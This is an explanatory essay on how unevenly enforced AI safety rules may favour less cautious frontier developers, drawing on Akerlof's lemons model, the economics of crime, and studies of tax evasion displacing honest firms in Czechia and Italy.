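# Which AI developers remain when safety rules bind only those who comply

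## How a rule that binds only the compliant changes an industry

A company that follows a safety rule spends money and staff time on it and often loses speed, which together make up its compliance cost. If a regulator enforces the rule unevenly, only the companies that comply bear this cost. Over time they may shrink while the companies that ignore the rule grow, which is close to the opposite of the rule's purpose. This problem is old in taxation, sport and finance, and it now also applies to the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence.

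Suppose two AI developers of equal size, A and B, are about to release equally good models. The government has told both to wait 30 days while testers check whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. A waits, but B releases its model on schedule and isn't penalized. For a month, customers who want the newest model can get it only from B. Some sign contracts, and B spends the income on its next model. A's executives must then decide how to handle their own next release.

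The case is invented, though the rule resembles a real one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal vetting of the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily, at least officially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, lists losing market share to less cautious competitors as one risk of delaying a release for extra testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of voluntary safety commitments, warned in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that incomplete enforcement "could end up disadvantaging responsible actors".

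In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models AI companies competing to reach a very advanced system, where arriving early improves a company's chance of winning commercial leadership. In the model, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by about 2.5. If the 30-day hold set A's whole programme back by a month, an even contest between A and B would become roughly 52 to 48 in B's favour. A year's delay would make it 71 to 29. These odds are only illustrative, because Gan chose the figure behind them to make the model reproduce an assumed speed of racing. Still, they suggest that one short hold does little harm to A and that delays that accumulate are the greater concern.

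A and B are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop such models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy each developer writes for itself on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model. Nine define capability thresholds, meaning the developer must add protections once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making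 a biological weapon. Eight set conditions under which the developer would stop building the model.

### Four gaps in enforcement

Partial enforcement means that a rule applies on paper to a whole industry, or should, but some firms can break or avoid it with little penalty. The safety frameworks are a mild example. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later. The promise was voluntary, so companies that broke it faced no fine. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

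Enforcement can fail at four points.

A safety rule may not cover every developer. Legislators often exempt small companies because a fixed compliance cost weighs more on them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, puts extra duties on developers above a revenue threshold. Legislators raised that threshold from $100 million to $500 million while narrowing the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A developer with $400 million in revenue can therefore skip the extra duties without breaking the law.

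A covered firm may break the rule without anyone noticing. If its framework promises five tests but it runs only three because it is short of time, very little of that would be visible from outside. The *International AI Safety Report* gives three reasons why few outsiders have checked whether developers follow their frameworks: most frameworks are recent, developers publish little about what they do, and no standard external audit exists.

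A firm caught breaking a safety rule may face only a small penalty. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released several models without publishing the risk ratings that its own framework promises (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. If a court had found against it, OpenAI would have owed at most $1 million per violation, which is less than one percent of the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. Bad publicity might have cost it a good deal more. Later that month, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms in part as "police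 yourselves".

Finally, the firm may be somewhere the regulator has no power. Developers often build a system in one country and offer it in many others. A government can try to control what foreign companies sell to its citizens, but it cannot inspect a laboratory abroad. A firm that started under a strict regulator can also move to another country.

These gaps are worth distinguishing because fixing one does nothing to fix another. Raising fines tenfold doesn't affect an exempt firm, and covering more firms achieves little if nobody checks whether they comply. A developer in any of these gaps is free to do as it likes, so its conduct depends on its caution, meaning how much it will give up to avoid harming others, apart from any penalty. It therefore matters a great deal whether competition helps or hurts cautious developers.

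### Akerlof's used cars

Economists call it adverse selection when the terms of a market drive out its better participants and keep its worse ones. The classic model, from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), is about used cars. Akerlof chose them because they are easy to picture and did not claim the example was realistic.

Someone who has owned a car for a while knows whether it is good or a "lemon" (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer cannot tell. Good cars and lemons must therefore sell at the same price. Because buyers know that some of the cars are lemons, that price is below what a good car is worth, so owners of good cars would rather keep them. Once they withdraw, the average car on sale is worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

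Akerlof's numerical version shows how far this can go. Put into dollars, it has owners who value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, with every value equally common, and buyers who would value any given car at half as much again. Trade ought to be easy, since a car worth $1,000 to its owner is worth $1,500 to a buyer. Now suppose the going price is $1,000:

- Only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell.
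- The average car on offer is therefore worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay $1,000.
- If the price drops to $750, the better cars among those disappear. The average is now worth $375 to its owner and about $563 to a buyer, who again refuses.

The same thing happens at any price *p* up to $2,000. The average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Above $2,000 every owner will sell, but the average car is then worth only $1,500 to a buyer. So nobody trades at any price, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

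Akerlof concluded that in business more broadly, "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". The damage from a cheat includes the sales that honest traders never make as well as the losses of the cheat's own customers. A seems to be in very similar trouble.

### Why the AI case fits only loosely

Akerlof's result depends entirely on the buyer's ignorance. If buyers could inspect the cars, each car would sell for what it was worth and the good ones would return to the market. The problem with A and B can arise even when buyers are fully informed. B's customers can read in the newspaper that B skipped the tests and buy the model anyway, because it works well and arrived a month earlier. If the model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the people who suffer will have had no part in the sale. Economists treat this as a separate kind of market failure, in which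 the price of a product leaves out part of its cost to society.

Akerlof made a similar distinction when comparing the used-car model with Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Akerlof called the comparison "instructive, but not complete", because people presumably can tell good coins from bad ones. Bad coins drive out good ones because they buy just as much. AI developers under a partly enforced rule look more like the coins than the cars, because tested and untested models sell for the same price and the untested ones cost less to bring to market.

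Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the lemons problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. These remedies inform buyers about quality or give them recourse when a product disappoints. Publishing B's test record would therefore help a customer who wanted a safe model and could not identify one, but it would not affect a customer who knew the record and did not care.

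Hidden quality still plays a part, both for regulators when they cannot detect a breach and for buyers who want a reliable system. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a user study with a simulated market of good AI systems and bad ones, or "lemons". Some of the lemons score well on outside tests, and users receive different amounts of information about quality. The paper argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption, provided that low-accuracy labels reliably mark the lemons. But an inaccurate system mainly hurts the person relying on it, so that person has a strong reason to read the badge.

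Buyers who can see how safe a model is, and who care, might even reverse the effect and create a "race to the top". *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to firms that bear costs when the model is unsafe. Those firms will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally raises the seller's investment in safety. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes a related case from practice, arguing that a hospital or a bank has to defend its decisions afterwards, so it can adopt AI faster when it can show who checked the system.

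These are serious objections to any claim that careful firms must lose. They are strongest where the harm falls on the customer, as when a bank's lending model fails, and much weaker for harms to strangers, the kind A spent 30 days testing for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also assumes perfect enforcement when it turns to regulation, so it does not address rules that bind only those who comply. *Who Can Say No?* concedes that if buyers do not ask about governance, the first company to pay for good governance gets nothing in return.

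### What can happen to the firms

Suppose that most buyers do not ask. Several different things could follow, and discussions of AI policy tend to run them together.

Displacement occurs when B takes market share from A because B does not pay the cost of compliance. A becomes smaller but does not otherwise change. If B grows because it built a better model, that is not displacement and is no evidence about the rule, even if B is careless.

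If displacement goes far enough, or A's owners expect it to, A may exit, meaning it stops building frontier models altogether. Whether it exits depends on its outside option, which is what it can get by leaving the market. A company with a profitable search engine or cloud business can leave more easily than one that sells only AI models. Individual employees have outside options too, and a careful researcher may leave a company that stays.

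Adaptation means that A stays in the market and becomes less careful. It might shorten its tests, or it might weaken its framework and still comply with it fully. Revisions are routine. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, including a new major version in February 2026, though one cannot tell from the count whether the promises became weaker or stronger. Some developers may plan to adapt in advance. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could contain "escape clauses", which would release a developer if a rival outside the commitments came close to building more capable models.

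Regulatory leakage occurs when an activity or a person moves from a strictly supervised regime to a laxer one. To the strict regulator this looks the same as exit, because the risky work has left its territory, but the work continues elsewhere with less supervision. Opponents of regulation often cite the threat of leakage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that industry testimony prominently features a "brain drain" of founders and firms to the United States, Dubai and other places with a friendlier reputation. Companies that want lighter rules have an obvious reason to predict this, so the prediction is weak evidence that they would move.

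In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its standards in response to the others. Developer B skips a test, so developer A shortens one, and B then drops another. Governments can do the same, each loosening its rules because another has. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the investor and Trump adviser David Sacks, who defended the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI by saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

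Rivals don't necessarily speed up when one company slows down. In the main scenario of Gan's model, three companies each put half of their computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company cuts that share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. When the prize for winning is smaller, rivals in the model speed up if one company slows slightly.

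### Two ways for an industry to become less careful

Displacement and adaptation both make an industry less careful on average, but in different ways. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Three developers have caution levels of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the industry average weights each developer by market share.

| Developer | Caution at first | Share at first | Share after displacement | Caution after adaptation |
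|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 40% | 25% | 0.7 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Careless | 0.2 | 20% | 35% | 0.2 |
| **Industry average** | **0.56** | | **0.47** | **0.405** |

At first, average caution weighted by market share is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.56. The careless developer then takes 15 points of market share from the careful one, and the average falls to 0.47. This fall of 0.09 is selection, because no developer's caution has changed. Next, competitive pressure lowers the caution of the careful and middling developers by 0.1 each, while market shares stay the same. The average falls by a further 0.065, to 0.405, through adaptation.

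The same split works for any number of firms. Selection is each developer's change in market share times its old caution, summed over all developers. Adaptation is each developer's new market share times its change in caution, summed the same way. The order of the steps affects the answer somewhat. If adaptation had come first, it would have accounted for 0.08 of the fall and selection for 0.075. In real data, both happen at once, so a small difference between the two means little.

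Exit is the extreme form of selection. If the careful developer had left at the start and the other two had divided its customers in proportion to their size, the average would have fallen immediately from 0.56 to 0.40, without any adaptation.

The average can also be misleading if a single reckless release could cause a catastrophe. In that case, the careless developer's caution, which is 0.2 throughout, may matter more than any average in the bottom row. Market share would still matter, because a developer with 35% of the market has more money to build powerful models than one with 20%.

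The two routes leave an industry in different conditions. If a regulator closed the enforcement gaps just after the shift in market share, the careful developer would be smaller but just as careful, and it could win its customers back. If the regulator waited until after the adaptation, no developer with a caution of 0.8 would be left to grow.

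## When a firm complies, cheats, moves or leaves

A developer whose rivals ignore a safety rule can keep complying, start cheating, move somewhere with laxer rules or leave the market. Its choice depends largely on how much it would earn from each. The usual way to analyse such a choice comes from the economics of crime.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things. The number of offences a person commits depends on the chance of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all term that includes legal income and willingness to break the law.

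In 1972 the economists Allingham and Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax. A taxpayer in their model treats undeclared income like a risky investment that pays off unless an auditor finds it. As Sandmo explains in *An Evasive Topic*, hiding some income pays whenever the tax rate exceeds the penalty rate multiplied by the chance of detection. If the penalty rate is double the tax rate, it pays at any chance of detection below one half. Realistic audit rates are well below 10%, so the model seems to predict that almost everyone evades tax, which critics have called implausible.

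Sandmo gives several reasons why fewer people might cheat on their taxes. They may overestimate the risk of getting caught. Employers in most Western countries report wages to the tax office, so hiding them is pointless. And some people would feel bad about cheating, so they would evade only if the gains outweighed this "conscience tax."

### One firm's choice

The same pieces make a simple model of a firm under a safety rule. Let P be the firm's profit before it pays for compliance, and k its compliance cost. Let p be the chance that the regulator catches and penalises a cheat, F the fine, and t the firm's own distaste for cheating, expressed in money. Let u be the firm's outside option. Then:

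- complying pays P − k
- cheating pays P − pF − t
- leaving pays u

The firm picks the option with the largest payoff. It prefers cheating to complying when pF + t is less than k, and it stays in the market only if the better of those two options yields more than u.

For an AI developer, t is roughly its caution measured in money. The two differ when a developer thinks a rule is pointless, because it can care a good deal about harm and still break that rule with a clear conscience.

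Suppose P = 100, k = 30, p = 0.1, F = 100 and u = 80. A firm gets 70 if it complies and 80 if it leaves. A firm with no distaste for cheating (t = 0) gets 90 by cheating, so it stays and cheats. Cheating would give a firm with t = 15 only 75 and a firm with t = 40 only 50, so both leave, and only the firm with no distaste for cheating remains in the market.

If the outside option is worth only 60, the firm with t = 15 stays and cheats, since cheating yields 75, more than the 70 from complying or the 60 from leaving. The firm with t = 40 stays and complies for 70. The t = 15 firm has the same scruples as before, but the worse outside option leads it to adapt by cheating rather than exit.

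| Conditions | Comply | Cheat (t = 0 / 15 / 40) | Leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 100, p = 0.1, u = 80 | 70 | 90 / 75 / 50 | 80 | One cheats, two leave |
| P = 100, p = 0.1, u = 60 | 70 | 90 / 75 / 50 | 60 | Two cheat, one complies |
| P = 100, p = 0.4, u = 80 | 70 | 60 / 45 / 20 | 80 | All leave |
| P = 115, p = 0.4, u = 80 | 85 | 75 / 60 / 35 | 80 | All comply |

Complying has a payoff of 70. When a firm's outside option is worth more than that, the firm does not comply, however much it dislikes cheating. Firms with strong scruples leave, and the others cheat.

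Better enforcement alone doesn't fix this. If the regulator raises the chance of detection to 0.4, no firm would choose to cheat, but complying still pays only 70 and all three firms leave. Profits also have to recover. They might once cheating stops, because a firm that saves 30 on compliance can undercut its rivals and lower prices across the industry. If P rises to 115 when nobody undercuts, complying pays 85 and all three firms comply. Higher profits alone would not be enough either. With P = 115 and p still at 0.1, the firms with t = 0 and t = 15 would cheat, for payoffs of 105 and 90.

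In this model only the product pF matters, so a 40% chance of a fine of 100 deters as much as a 10% chance of a fine of 400. Becker pointed out that rare but heavy punishment can cost society less, because catching offenders takes police and courts. However, in estimates for seven serious crimes in American states, offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment. Raising fines also fails when the offender cannot pay or when the law caps them, as California's SB 53 does. For a frontier developer, a capped fine can work like a fee for breaking the rule, and its choice then depends mostly on its scruples and its outside option.

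So far t has been fixed, but a firm's scruples may depend on what it sees others do. Sandmo suggests that a taxpayer probably feels less guilt about evasion when it seems common, so a society can settle into either widespread honesty or widespread cheating. Research on corruption suggests something similar, since a person loses more by being honest where most people are corrupt. Suppose that watching its rivals cheat lowers the most scrupulous firm's t from 40 to 15. With an outside option of 60, it now cheats too. To make it comply again, the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection from 0.1 to at least 0.15, although the firm would have complied without any enforcement when its t was 40.

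### Leaving and moving

A company can exit a market without closing. In *Why Fairness Matters*, the economist Palda (2001) cites a *Financial Times* report that Shell Brasil was selling 285 service stations, many in remote regions, to another oil company. Shell said the sale would let it concentrate on the most profitable parts of its business. According to the newspaper, it had failed to compete there with smaller distributors that evaded taxes. Shell could invest its money elsewhere. A family that owned a single station would have had a much lower u, and the model predicts that it would be quicker to start evading taxes itself.

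By the same logic, if two AI developers have the same moderate scruples, the one with a large cloud business is more likely to give up frontier development, and the one that sells only AI models is more likely to cut corners. The number u leaves out some reasons to stay, including a developer's belief that its departure would make the industry more dangerous. Models of AI races address whether that would happen.

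A firm can also move to a laxer regime, which pays P − k′ − m, where k′ is the compliance cost there and m is the cost of moving. If P = 100, k′ = 5 and m = 12, moving pays 83. In the original example, the two firms that left for a payoff of 80 would now move, while the firm with t = 0 would still stay and cheat for 90.

Good enforcement can also fail if moving is cheap. When P = 115 and p = 0.4, complying pays 85 but moving pays 98, so all three firms move. They stay only if the move costs at least 25, enough to cancel what they save on compliance. A government can achieve much the same by applying its rule to everything sold within its borders, wherever the seller is based, because a firm that moves must still comply to reach those customers. Other governments may encourage firms to move. Hanousek and Palda (2007), in *Is there a Displacement Deadweight Loss from Tax Evasion?*, mention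 a warning from earlier research that a state may quietly compete for its neighbour's tax base by treating evaders leniently.

These figures assume that a firm has no distaste for moving. That is reasonable for a firm that objects to breaking the law, since moving is legal. A firm that worries about harm would save nothing by moving, because it would keep running its tests in the new country. The firms most likely to move are therefore law-abiding ones that see little value in the rule.

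### Palda's two traits

The firms in the example are equally efficient and differ only in honesty. In Palda's model, firms differ in both, and their survival depends on the combination.

A firm with efficiency A, a number between 0 and 1, spends 1/A to make one unit of a product. The government taxes the firm's inputs at a rate T, and the firm pays a fraction i of what it owes, from 0 if it evades the tax completely to 1 if it is fully honest. Each unit therefore costs the firm (1 + iT)/A, and the firm stays in business if this is no more than the market price.

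In a simple example, two firms compete for one place in a market where the tax rate is 50%. The efficient firm has A = 0.8 and makes a unit for 1.25. The inefficient firm has A = 0.625 and makes a unit for 1.60. Each firm either pays all its tax or evades all of it, which gives four possible pairings.

| Efficient firm | Inefficient firm | Costs including tax | Survivor | Extra production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
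| Honest | Honest | 1.875 and 2.40 | Efficient | 0 |
| Evades | Evades | 1.25 and 1.60 | Efficient | 0 |
| Evades | Honest | 1.25 and 2.40 | Efficient | 0 |
| Honest | Evades | 1.875 and 1.60 | Inefficient | 0.35 |

The less efficient firm wins in only one pairing, when it evades the tax and its more efficient competitor is honest. Society then spends 0.35 more than necessary on each unit. Palda calls this waste the displacement loss. The loss excludes the tax itself, because that money goes to the government and isn't wasted.

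The correlation between efficiency and honesty determines how often the bad pairing occurs. If efficient firms are always honest and inefficient ones always evade, it occurs every time and the loss is 0.35. If the traits are unrelated and all four pairings are equally common, the average loss is about 0.09. In a large market with many grades of both traits, a few inefficient firms will evade well enough to beat more efficient rivals, even if efficient firms are usually more dishonest. The loss disappears only when the correlation is −1, so that firms rank in the same order by efficiency and by dishonesty. Ranking them by total cost then gives the same order as ranking them by production cost, so evasion doesn't change which firms survive.

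Palda simulated a market in which both traits follow bell curves and customers buy a fixed amount, so that exactly half of the potential firms can sell. The tax then affects which firms produce but not how much is produced in total. Average production costs rose with the tax rate when the traits were positively correlated, uncorrelated, or even somewhat negatively correlated. The loss reached 15% of the value of the industry's output in the worst case simulated. In the earlier *Evasive Ability and the Efficiency Cost of the Underground Economy* (1998), Palda described the worst case as severe adverse selection, in which high-cost producers make all the output.

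The loss does not always rise with the correlation, and in the fixed-output simulations it fell slightly over the lowest range of correlations. When Palda instead let every firm stay in business and choose how much to produce, average costs fell steadily as the correlation rose. In that version evaders produce too much and honest firms too little, which is wasteful whichever firms are efficient. The correlation therefore matters most when evasion determines which firms survive.

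The sign of the correlation has to come from data. Hanousek and Palda estimated a weak positive correlation for Czech retail and construction firms, and a model of the Italian economy also suggests a positive one. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), the model implies that full tax enforcement would raise the market share of more productive and innovative businesses by almost eight percentage points.

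### From efficiency and honesty to capability and caution

For AI developers, efficiency corresponds to capability, meaning how good a model a developer can build on a given budget. Honesty corresponds to caution, and the tax corresponds to the cost of complying with a safety rule. The comparison is useful, but it changes what counts as a loss.

A tax moves money from the firm to the government, whereas safety tests use up staff time and computing power to lower the risk to other people. When a careless developer displaces a careful one, society saves that time and computing power but loses the protection the tests provided.

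Palda's model also assigns no value to honesty itself. If the most capable developers are also the least careful, the displacement loss is zero, because the best producers survive. This is the worst case for safety, since the developers with the most powerful models skip the tests. If capable developers tend to be careful, partial enforcement puts them at a disadvantage, and the industry can become both less capable and less careful. But their skill gives them some protection. In the tax example, an honest firm survives against a complete evader only if it is more than 50% more efficient. If safety work adds 5% to a developer's costs, an efficiency advantage of slightly more than 5% is enough.

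Large differences in ability can therefore outweigh a great deal of cheating. In *Informality and Development*, La Porta and Shleifer (2014) studied unregistered businesses in poor countries, which by their owners' estimates evade about three quarters of their taxes. On average these businesses add only 20% as much value per worker as registered firms, and La Porta and Shleifer conclude that they don't threaten registered firms. The evidence applies less well to close rivals. Unregistered businesses hardly compete with registered firms, since they mostly sell crude goods to poor customers and only 2% of them sell to large firms. Between two frontier developers with similar models and the same corporate customers, a small saving on compliance could decide which one wins a contract.

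### When careful firms can win

In the original example, a firm that cheats earns 20 more than one that complies, because it saves 30 and expects to pay 10 in fines. That gap drives selection. Other things can narrow it, but the firm's distaste for cheating doesn't, because distaste affects what the firm chooses and not how much money it has to invest afterwards.

Customers may pay extra for safety, especially if they would bear the harm themselves. If a complying firm can earn an additional 20 by charging more, it closes the gap.

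Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue in *The Morality of Markets* that tougher competition need not make each firm less ethical, even if customers prefer suppliers that cut corners. Suppose an extra safety step loses a firm two customers, each worth 30 in profit, costing it 60. In a more competitive market, the same step might lose it six customers, but competition has also cut the profit on each to 10, so the cost is still 60. In their model, these two effects cancel exactly if prices are flexible and both the firm's ethical concern and the cost of behaving well grow in proportion to its sales.

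That last assumption is doubtful for AI, because a developer tests a model once, however many people use it. Dewatripont and Tirole extend their result to some other cost structures, but they also find an exception. A highly ethical supplier imitates its less ethical rivals if it would lose money at its preferred standard and customers favour less ethical suppliers. Their result also concerns how each firm behaves, so a careful firm could keep its standards and still lose customers.

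The effect of competition also depends on what customers can see. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, changed one assumption in the model, so that customers know only the industry's average conduct. A firm then bears the full cost of its own care but shares the reward with its rivals. If customers would pay 12 more for some extra care, a monopolist collects the whole 12, but one of four equal firms collects only 3, so more rivals mean less care. If customers prefer corner-cutting, more rivals mean more care, because a careful firm among four loses only 3 while a careful monopolist loses 12. Publishing each developer's safety record therefore helps careful developers when customers value safety, but can hurt them when customers mainly want speed. Ponthière and Stevens, in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, object to the original result more broadly, arguing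 that markets transmit moral values imperfectly and so produce too few moral actions.

Legal liability can narrow the gap even if customers and regulators do nothing. If skipping the tests adds a 1% chance of causing damage for which a court would award 2,000, the expected cost is 20, which equals the advantage of cheating. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If it could pay only 500, the expected cost would fall to 5, however great the damage. Liability therefore deters companies least from risking the largest disasters, which safety rules are most needed to prevent.

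Companies seem to suffer little reputational loss when the people they harm are not their customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies' stock market value fell after environmental violations by about as much as their legal penalties. This suggests that investors expected the companies to pay the penalties and lose little else. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Pollution mostly harms people who live near a site, and they may never buy the company's products. The same may be true of the victims of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. However, AI developers depend on scarce researchers, who may care more about their employer's conduct than a polluter's customers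 care about the polluter's.

Firms may also comply because a rule is cheap to follow. If compliance cost only 8 in the original example, each of the three firms would earn 92 by complying, and all would do so even with a 10% chance of detection. Regulators can lower the cost by simplifying the rule, but this works only if they reduce the cost that deters firms. La Porta and Shleifer describe an experiment in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, that offered some unregistered firms free registration and a year of help from an accountant. The offer had no effect, perhaps because registered firms must also pay taxes. A visit from an inspector raised the chance of registering by 21 to 27 percentage points. A later survey by VoxDev likewise finds that stronger enforcement brings the most firms into the formal economy.

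Small changes can together make firms comply, even if the regulator gets no better at catching cheats. Suppose a complying firm earns extra profit b from customers who value compliance, and a cheating firm expects additional liability L. A complying firm then earns more than an equally capable cheat when pF + L + b > k, and it stays in the market when P + b − k > u. With the original numbers, b = 12 and L = 10 are enough to make all three firms comply, because complying pays 82, while cheating pays at most 80 and leaving pays 80.

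Selection can even push careless firms out. Suppose that a careful developer already has a testing team and can comply for 15, while a careless one must spend 30. P is 100, the outside option is 80 and the chance of detection is 0.4. The careful developer complies and earns 85. The careless one could earn 70 by complying or at most 60 by cheating, both less than the outside option, so it leaves. But if compliance costs the remaining firm less because it is large and can spread the fixed cost of testing over more customers, the rule selects for size instead of caution.

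## Tax evasion and the displacement of honest firms

Taxes make a good test of displacement. The compliance cost is a sum of money, and an honest firm often sells the same product as a rival that cheats, so it is easier to trace a difference in how the two firms fare to the tax. Evaders hide their evasion, so researchers have relied on surveys, suspicious patterns in tax returns and models of whole economies.

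Tax enforcement is uneven largely because some income is much easier to check. Employers report wages to the tax office, but nobody files such a report for a plumber whose customers pay in cash. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011), a study based on tax audits in Denmark, found very little evasion of income reported by third parties and a good deal of evasion of self-reported income.

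Value added tax (VAT) has a similar safeguard. A business needs the seller's invoice to claim back the VAT on its supplies, so both firms have a record of the sale. Households can't claim VAT back, so they don't need an invoice for this purpose. Pessina (2020) notes in *Who Writes the Check to the Government Does Matter* that VAT compliance is lower in retail, where this chain of records ends.

### The flower importer and the Czech surveys

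A Czech flower merchant told Hanousek and Palda about bringing flowers from Holland in a refrigerated truck and paying full duty at the border. Some competitors smuggled flowers in the boots of their cars, without refrigeration. They could let half the flowers wilt and still profit, and the merchant was losing the market to them.

Some invented prices show how this can happen. Suppose a flower costs 20 crowns in Holland, trucking adds 5, and border taxes add 18. The honest merchant pays 43 crowns per flower. A smuggler who throws away every second flower pays 40 for each one sold (ignoring petrol) and can undercut the merchant. Without the taxes, the merchant's cost is 25 crowns, so society wastes 15 crowns on every flower the smuggler sells, which is the displacement loss in Palda's model.

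To find out whether such cases are common, Hanousek and Palda surveyed 426 Czech retail and construction firms, 107 in 2004 and 319 in 2005. Most respondents owned the company. About 71% agreed that firms that evade taxes threatened their business, and about the same proportion thought that firms evade because they would not survive if they paid in full. The second finding is consistent with both displacement, in which inefficient firms survive by cheating, and adaptation, in which decent firms start cheating because their rivals already do.

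Displacing honest firms wastes the most resources when the firms that evade tax are also less efficient. The respondents disagreed about whether they are. About 33% thought evaders tended to be more efficient, 32% thought they tended to be less efficient, and 35% did not know.

Hanousek and Palda also gave each respondent a grid of 25 boxes, with five levels of efficiency and five of tax honesty, and asked what percentage of firms in the industry belonged in each box. In the combined answers, more efficient firms tended to be slightly more honest, with a correlation of 0.14 or 0.17 depending on the statistic (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one).

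They then put the grid into Palda's model, setting the market price at 2 and assigning each box an efficiency and a share of tax paid, both between 0.2 and 1. Suppose the full tax equals a firm's production cost. A firm with an efficiency of 0.6 that pays a fifth of its tax has total costs of 1.2/0.6 = 2, equal to the market price, so it survives. A firm with an efficiency of 0.8 that pays four fifths has total costs of 1.8/0.8 = 2.25, so it closes, even though its production cost is 1.25 and the evader's is 1.67. Evaders of this kind are 2% of the firms in the grid, but they cause the whole estimated loss at this tax level.

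| Full tax as a share of production cost | Estimated displacement loss, as a share of industry costs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 100% | 2.7% |
| 150% | 9.8% |
| 200% | 5.3% |
| 250% | 13.1% |

Hanousek and Palda give the loss as 2.7% to 13.1%, which leaves out the zero in the top row. The other rows assume taxes at least as large as the cost of production. The loss also jumps up and down as the tax rises, because a grid of 25 boxes is so coarse.

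These estimates come from a model that uses people's opinions as inputs, and Hanousek and Palda say that they do not test a hypothesis. They also note that a grocer may know little about a supermarket's taxes. Small firms told the interviewers that large firms practiced "tax optimization", meaning legal avoidance, and may have counted it as evasion. They think this made efficient firms look less honest than they were, and so made the estimated loss too low.

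A more serious problem is that the respondents described firms already in business, whereas the model requires data on every firm that might enter the market. With a tax equal to production cost, 72% of the firms in the grid close in the model, although all of them were open at the time. The surveys are better evidence that many owners feel threatened by evaders. The owners may well be right, although the owner of a struggling firm has an obvious reason to blame a rival's cheating.

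### What evaders do to their competitors in Italy

Tax records can show what happens to firms without relying on what their rivals believe. Italy is a useful case because it taxes small businesses more lightly if their revenue stays below certain limits. In 2022, a self-employed person with revenue of up to €65,000 could pay a simple flat tax. Economists call such a limit a notch because the tax bill jumps when a firm crosses it. An extra euro of revenue can therefore leave the owner worse off.

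In *The Costs of Firm Growth*, Miglino and Roma counted Italian firms at each level of revenue. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts on either side of the €65,000 limit to predict how many firms should fall just below it. The actual number was 29% higher. Economists call such a cluster bunching. A smaller cluster was already forming around €85,000, where the limit was due to move in 2023.

Bernasconi, Buso and colleagues point out that bunching can come from real changes in work as well as from false reports, and that economic theory does not settle which. For example, a plumber who has earned €64,000 by early December may take the rest of the month off instead of hiding further income. *The efficiency costs of tax enforcement* looks at a case where false reports seem to dominate, that of firms that stay just below a revenue limit to avoid closer attention from the tax office. These firms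 lowered their reported revenue by an estimated 1.4% to 7.5%, but their reported spending on inputs barely changed, so they were probably hiding sales and producing about as much as before.

*The market externalities of tax evasion* (Di Marzio, Mocetti and Rubolino, 2024) studies how this kind of evasion affects competitors. The paper uses data on all Italian firms and measures evasion by the share of individual firms that manipulated their revenue to qualify for a lighter tax regime. Simply comparing markets with more and less evasion could mislead, because a local slump might both push firms into cheating and reduce everyone's revenue.

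Di Marzio and colleagues used changes in tax law to predict how many firms would cheat in each market, then looked at what happened to those firms' competitors. When the government makes a lighter tax regime more valuable, more firms have a reason to hide revenue, whether or not business is good. So if competitors do worse where the law gave more firms a reason to cheat, a slump is a less likely explanation.

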